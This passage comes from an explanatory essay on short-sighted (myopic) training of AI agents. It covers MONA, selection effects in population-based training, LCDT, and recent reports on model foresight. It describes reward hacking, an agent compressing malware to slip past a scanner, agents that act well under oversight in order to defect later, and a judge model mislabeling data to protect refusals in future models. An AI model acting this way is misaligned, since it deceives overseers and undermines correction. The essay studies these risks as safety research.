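The size of a step therefore matters. A single click can do little harm, but if each click is a step, the overseer has to judge a huge number of them. An agent whose step is a week of programming can plan and carry out an entire hack within it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and warn that this might have to be very short for a system far more capable than people.

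The main drawback is that the agent misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts at first thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared that first impression would have given the move little approval, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. AlphaGo's reward was correct, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a strange move with a high expected reward could be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer can't tell which.

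Ordinary mistakes by the overseer may do less harm. Farquhar and colleagues discuss an agent booking a restaurant table. If an inattentive overseer approves of a click on the menu instead of the booking page, the agent wastes a step. The overseer can then approve of going back, and is unlikely to immediately repeat the mistake, so the agent is somewhat inefficient but not useless. This works because the agent can undo a wrong click, which isn't true of many steps in the long tasks where short-sighted agents do worst.

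A commenter asked whether the overseer might as well choose the actions itself. That depends on how much easier it is to judge a step than to propose one. In both experiments with language models, the agents improved on the separate measures of quality during training, so they became better than the model they started from, which also judged the first step. But these agents also learned from the results of running their code and from the loan labels, and the test-writing agent started with instructions to program badly. The experiments therefore don't show how far an agent can surpass its overseer when it learns only from approval.

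The team justifies accepting these drawbacks with an example of developers training against a monitor. An agent rewarded for making money starts sending emails with malicious software. A scanner detects the software, and the developers penalize the agent each time. Ordinary training may then teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it, because doing so leads to more money later. With MONA, compressing the file brings no extra reward unless the overseer has a reason to approve of it, so the overseer doesn't have to recognize compression as a danger.

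### Learning the approval

In the grid, a perfect overseer gave the approval. Heath replaced it with one that had to learn from examples. One simple model estimates the probability that a move belongs to the intended behavior, and another estimates the probability that it belongs to the hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second, so a move with estimates of 70 percent and 20 percent gets an approval of 0.5.

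None of the agents trained this way returned to frequent hacking. The best one never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for the original MONA agents. Its average return was −0.363 under the corrected reward. An agent that wanders for 50 steps without delivering a box gets −0.5, so this one seems to have failed in most runs.

Heath acknowledges that an agent that can't do the task has little chance to hack. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and most of the results come from a single run. Longer training might produce the intended behavior, or it might bring the hack back. A useful control would be ordinary training for the same small number of steps. If that didn't lead to hacking either, the absence of hacking would not be evidence that the approval prevented it.

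The learned overseer also relied on the designers already knowing about the hack, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary. Someone had to label examples of the hack to train the overseer to recognize its moves. An overseer trained only on good behavior would be a harder test. The experiments did not try approval from simulated outcomes in the grid, which Heath leaves for later work. The team's ordering of approval sources by safety therefore remains mostly a conjecture, supported by the one loan experiment.

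### From small experiments to real training

MONA resembles the preference training of chat assistants. That training also gives a model little reason to set up a hack several turns ahead, but it lets the model earn approval through flattery. MONA can also add rewards from the environment, such as the result of running a program, and allow a limited horizon, so it covers a range of methods between preference training and ordinary reinforcement learning.

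Developers have also used feedback on individual steps, called process supervision, for some time. Farquhar and colleagues see this as separate from the choice to stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. All the agents in their main experiments received feedback on each step, but those with ordinary training still learned to hack because the reward for the final step also reinforced the earlier ones.

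Applying MONA to a model that reasons at length before answering would require approval for each part of its reasoning. In the discussion of the forum post, one of the researchers suggests that two AI systems could debate which next step is better while a person decides. The person would prefer several steps that each make sense over one large step that nobody can follow, even if the large step is correct. An approval model would learn from these decisions. No experiment has shown that such approval stays reliable over very long reasoning.

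In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They wrote that serious reward hacking was still rare and that developers could usually notice it and correct the reward. They made an exception for cases where developers can't accept even a low rate of hidden failures, such as when an agent must never learn to evade a monitor. METR's checks for scoring exploits suggest that their case for waiting has since weakened.

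The method's effect on competitive performance is still unknown. When a commenter asked for tests on tasks that weren't chosen because they allow reward hacking, the team replied that they wanted these too, but the core members had moved on to other projects. No leading developer appears to have reported using MONA to train a released model, and the published experiments with language models use only two-step tasks. Heath's follow-up uses the grid, where the best plan is simple enough to calculate. A test on long software tasks would have to measure both how many hacks MONA prevents and how many good plans the overseer fails to recognize.

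## How long-range incentives return under short-sighted training

Developers who use MONA control which rewards reinforce an action. But training can involve other choices, such as which agents to keep, and those can favor agents that influence their own future even if every agent learns only from immediate reward.

### Selection among short-sighted learners

A news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by improving its predictions or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, they built small environments to test when a learner exploits such shifts.

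In one of them, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs 1/2 immediately and adds 1 to the reward on the next step:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. But with γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and defecting gives a higher immediate reward at every step, so a truly short-sighted agent defects. Cooperation stands for any investment in the agent's own future, so an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

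Agents that learned only from immediate reward almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. It ranks the learners by their reward on the last step alone, so it never adds up rewards over time. With large populations, the agents often failed the test.

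The reason is that a learner that cooperates with a fixed probability c earns on average

c − c/2 − 1/2 = (c − 1)/2

The first term is the reward gained from having cooperated on the previous step, and the second is the reward lost by cooperating now. Learning from immediate reward lowers c because it responds only to the second term. Comparing whole learners favors a high c, because a learner that cooperates often now probably also cooperated a step ago. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which make selection more frequent.

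Agents failed even with T = 1, when selection is based on a single step. Krueger and colleagues tested two suspected causes separately: a longer time scale, and the correlation between an agent's present policy and its previous move. When they replaced population-based training with a method that raises the total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

The experiment on the correlation used ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, one learner and no outer selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. While the agent mostly cooperates, cooperating usually earns 0. An occasional exploratory defection earns 1/2, which makes defecting look better. But once the agent switches, its defections follow earlier defections and earn −1/2, so its estimate for defecting soon falls and it returns to cooperation.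 A discount factor of zero therefore didn't guarantee short-sighted behavior, even in a game with two actions.

The problem also appeared in a second test, where a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, its expected squared error on that number rises by at least 0.25, but the other number becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. Ordinary training produced predictions near 0, while population-based training again favored accepting the larger error to make the other number predictable.

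### Rotating the environments

The remedy that Krueger and colleagues propose, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. Another learner then receives the benefit of its cooperation. If the learner that previously occupied the copy cooperated with probability c′, the present learner earns on average

c′ − c/2 − 1/2

With swapping, an agent's cooperation only lowers its own reward relative to the others, so selection no longer favors cooperating. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without outer selection. The main exception was a population of ten with T = 1, where agents in the dilemma still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

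Swapping didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of a news service, where showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic and users who dislike the top article visit less often. Population-based training used 20 small neural networks that learned to predict clicks, and selected among them every 10 steps. Over 20 runs, predictions became accurate sooner than without selection, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Interests always shift somewhat in this simulation, so recommenders should be compared at equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused more shift than the others above 60 percent accuracy and less below it. Only fairly accurate predictors seem to have learned to increase the shift.

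The same thing could happen outside a formal training algorithm. Suppose a company trains ten recommenders on immediate clicks, gives each its own group of users for a month, and keeps the one with the best click figures in the last week. That recommender may be the one that changed its users most. If developers trained several agents with MONA and kept the one with the highest total reward, they could also select a multi-step reward hack that had appeared by chance, even though MONA never reinforced its early steps.

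### Cooperation without a reward

Agents at different steps might also cooperate by reasoning about one another. The earlier button gives an agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next, so an agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. But *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that the agent may think its predecessor reasoned the same way. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0. Treating one's own choice as a guide to what similar agents choose is called superrationality.

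The agents don't have to be exact copies. Let q₁ be the probability that the predecessor pressed if this agent presses, and q₀ the probability if it refrains. Pressing is worth 1 − 10q₁ and refraining −10q₀, so the agent refrains whenever

q₁ − q₀ > 0.1

This condition has no discount factor. The agent gives no weight to the next episode, and its choice doesn't change what its predecessor did. The Q-learning agent behaved similarly without any such reasoning, because its past moves were correlated with its present one.

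Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. Suppose that pressing reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10, and that an agent doesn't know which step it is in. If it treats its decision as the decision at every step, it won't press when it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is past step 1,000. A model might be similarly unsure whether it is in training or already in use.

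*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* turns this into a small decision problem. Under oversight, an agent that defects earns 1 and the run ends. If it cooperates, it earns nothing and moves on to a stage without oversight, where defecting earns 4. The agent can't tell the two stages apart. With one stage of each kind, defecting with probability d earns on average

d + 4(1 − d)d

This peaks at about 1.56 when d = 5/8, compared with 1 for an agent that always defects. The best policy therefore sometimes behaves well under oversight so that it can defect later.

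It is unclear how likely current models are to coordinate like this. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that common reinforcement learning methods teach reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas, because these methods reinforce single actions. The commenter expects coordination when training selects whole policies, as in population-based training, but still worries about agents that are uncertain where they are.

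### A decision rule that ignores other agents

One response is to design an agent that can't reason in these ways. Causal decision theory partly achieves this, because it counts only what a choice causes. The predecessor has already acted, so the agent presses the button. But a causal agent still exploits any influence it has over people and its own later choices, and it may rewrite itself if another way of deciding would earn more reward.

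Hubinger proposes LCDT (Lonely CDT) as an answer. An LCDT agent starts with a causal diagram of its situation that labels each agent's decisions. Before choosing, it cuts the last link in every path from its current decision to any other agent's decision or to its own later decisions. It then assumes that those decisions follow fixed probabilities whatever it does. The cuts apply only while it is choosing, so it can keep an accurate model of how people respond to it the rest of the time.

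Suppose an agent earns 1 for matching a person's choice in each of two rounds, where it knows what the person will choose, and 10 for a match in a third. In the third round, the person picks one of two options at random, unless the agent was wrong both times before. In that case the person copies the agent. The two plans are worth:

| Plan | First two rounds | Third round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
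| Imitate correctly | 2 | 10 × 1/2 = 5 | 7 |
| Fail on purpose, then get copied | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A causal agent that counts all three rounds fails on purpose. An LCDT agent in the first round assumes that its choice can't affect the person's choice in the third, so the later 10 gives it no reason to prefer either option, and it takes the 1. It does the same in the second round and ends with 7 on average.

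In the problem with and without oversight, LCDT always defects. It expects its action to have no effect on the overseer, so it considers only the unsupervised stage, where defecting is better. Developers would prefer this to deception because they can see the bad behavior during training and correct it, though LCDT doesn't itself replace the bad goal with a good one.

The rule greatly limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, because it believes the request will change nothing. For the same reason, it is indifferent between all actions if its reward is a person's approval. An approval-directed LCDT agent would need a score that its model doesn't treat as another agent's decision. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* therefore recommends the rule mainly for imitation (of HCH, for example), where the agent has to predict other agents but not influence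 them.

Cutting the links to its own later decisions also makes the agent a worse planner. If it assumes it will pick its second action by coin toss after option B, it values B at 7.5 rather than 12. It still prefers B to A, but not if it assumes it will choose the good second action only one time in ten. The post gives no clear way to calculate what the agent should assume about itself.

LCDT doesn't rule out option C either, because test files aren't agents. If the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of rewriting them once it has access, it values C at 2 + 20/2 = 12, more than B.

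All of this depends on which parts of the agent's model are labeled as agents. If the agent models a person as a collection of cells, none of which is an agent, it cuts no causal links and may deceive the person. In the discussion of his 2021 post, Hubinger concedes that having to specify what an agent is makes the rule less natural than he would like, and he expects the final solution to look different. LCDT also only describes how an agent should decide, so developers would still have to train a neural network to decide that way and check that it does.

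### The same behavior for different reasons

Training can only act on differences that show up in behavior. As Hubinger pointed out, a deceptive model would behave well in training too. If an honest model and a deceptive one would both pass all of a million training episodes, the results give developers no evidence about which one they have.

Short-sighted training would remove the deceptive model if the model's plans reduced its reward. Refraining from pressing the button, for example, immediately gives up a reward of 1. But a deceptive model in training may give up nothing that the developers measure. In that case, it loses a chance to act on its own goals while its good behavior earns full reward, so even MONA would not correct it.

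Recent observations suggest that some language models consider what happens after an episode, even though most models don't learn from rewards that cross from one episode to the next. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes standard behavioral tests in which GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. For example, it sometimes considered that a bad action could be reinforced and become more common, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers, who work at the safety lab Apollo Research, hadn't tried to produce such reasoning.

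They describe it as occasional and give no rate. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but they warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming", or reasoning about how a task will be graded, during reinforcement learning. If they are right, the model learned to think about its own training by seeking immediate reward, which would be a problem for a safeguard based on rewards.

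Anthropic reported that its monitoring of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, found no long-horizon strategic deception. This doesn't rule out the kind of reasoning seen in GLM-5.3, because a model can reason about later training without deceiving anyone.

The GLM-5.3 examples show that a model can think beyond the episode even if its rewards stop there. They are weaker evidence about what causes its actions, because a model may write down a consideration that has no effect on its choice. They also don't show that short-sighted training fails, because GLM-5.3 isn't known to have been trained that way.

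An experiment can test that effect by changing only the later consequence. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes one by Anthropic, in which Claude judged whether another Claude had complied with an instruction. The other model had refused, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The judge was told that this label would turn the refusal into a negative training example and make refusals rarer in later models. It often gave the wrong label, and some of its reasoning mentioned protecting the refusal. When Anthropic reversed the effect of the labels on training, wrong labels from Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4 to 3.3 (presumably percent).

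If the post describes the experiment accurately, Claude acted differently because of the effect on later models. But Anthropic had stated that effect explicitly, so the result doesn't show how often a model would consider it in ordinary work.

The same post proposes deliberately giving agents more foresight. It argues that some agents break rules to finish a task because their training examples end when the task does. Developers could extend those examples to include what might happen afterward, such as an investigation or the loss of permissions, and train agents to predict it. The post acknowledges that this is dangerous, since an agent willing to sacrifice its present task for later models is also better able to scheme over long periods.

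### What could show that an agent is short-sighted

A useful test would hold the task and the immediate reward fixed, vary what happens later, and check whether the agent's choices change. If they do, the agent isn't short-sighted. An agent whose choices stay the same may be short-sighted, but it may also have missed the later benefit or recognized the test. Krueger and colleagues made their environments extremely simple so that agents would be less likely to miss the later benefit, but a capable model can also recognize a simple test more easily.

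A model may behave very differently when it recognizes a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Claude models were given a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by mentioning a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. The drop for Fable 5.2 means that good behavior in a recognizable test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. It doesn't show long-range planning, because a model that cares only about its present score also has a reason to behave well when it expects a grader to look for cheating.

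OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, metagaming had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell from a model's reasoning whether the model thought it was in training.

Developers could use training records to check whether any part of the process, including their choice among finished agents, rewards influence on later steps. They could also search the model's reasoning throughout training, as Højmark and Newman recommend. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This method might show whether reward-seeking produces reasoning about future training. But a model can keep foresight it already had even if training doesn't reward it.

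The most direct evidence of whether a model is short-sighted would come from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A model can represent the distant future and still be short-sighted in Hubinger's sense. An imitator of a bridge engineer, for example, has to predict corrosion over a century, but it is short-sighted as long as it doesn't choose its actions for the sake of the bridge. To show that a model is short-sighted, researchers would have to find its representations of later benefits, change them and show that its choices stay the same wherever those benefits shouldn't matter. They would also have to show that they hadn't missed any of these representations.

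Current methods can't do this reliably. One of them adds a steering vector, a pattern meant to strengthen or weaken a particular concept, to the model's internal activity. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary by Smith, reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute used such vectors to suppress the model GLM-5's awareness of being tested, then measured how often it resorted to blackmail. Vectors made from unrelated material, such as where to place a book, changed the rate just as much. A similar test for short-sightedness would be hard to interpret, because adding any vector could change the model's choice, and a vector that missed the relevant representation could leave it unchanged.
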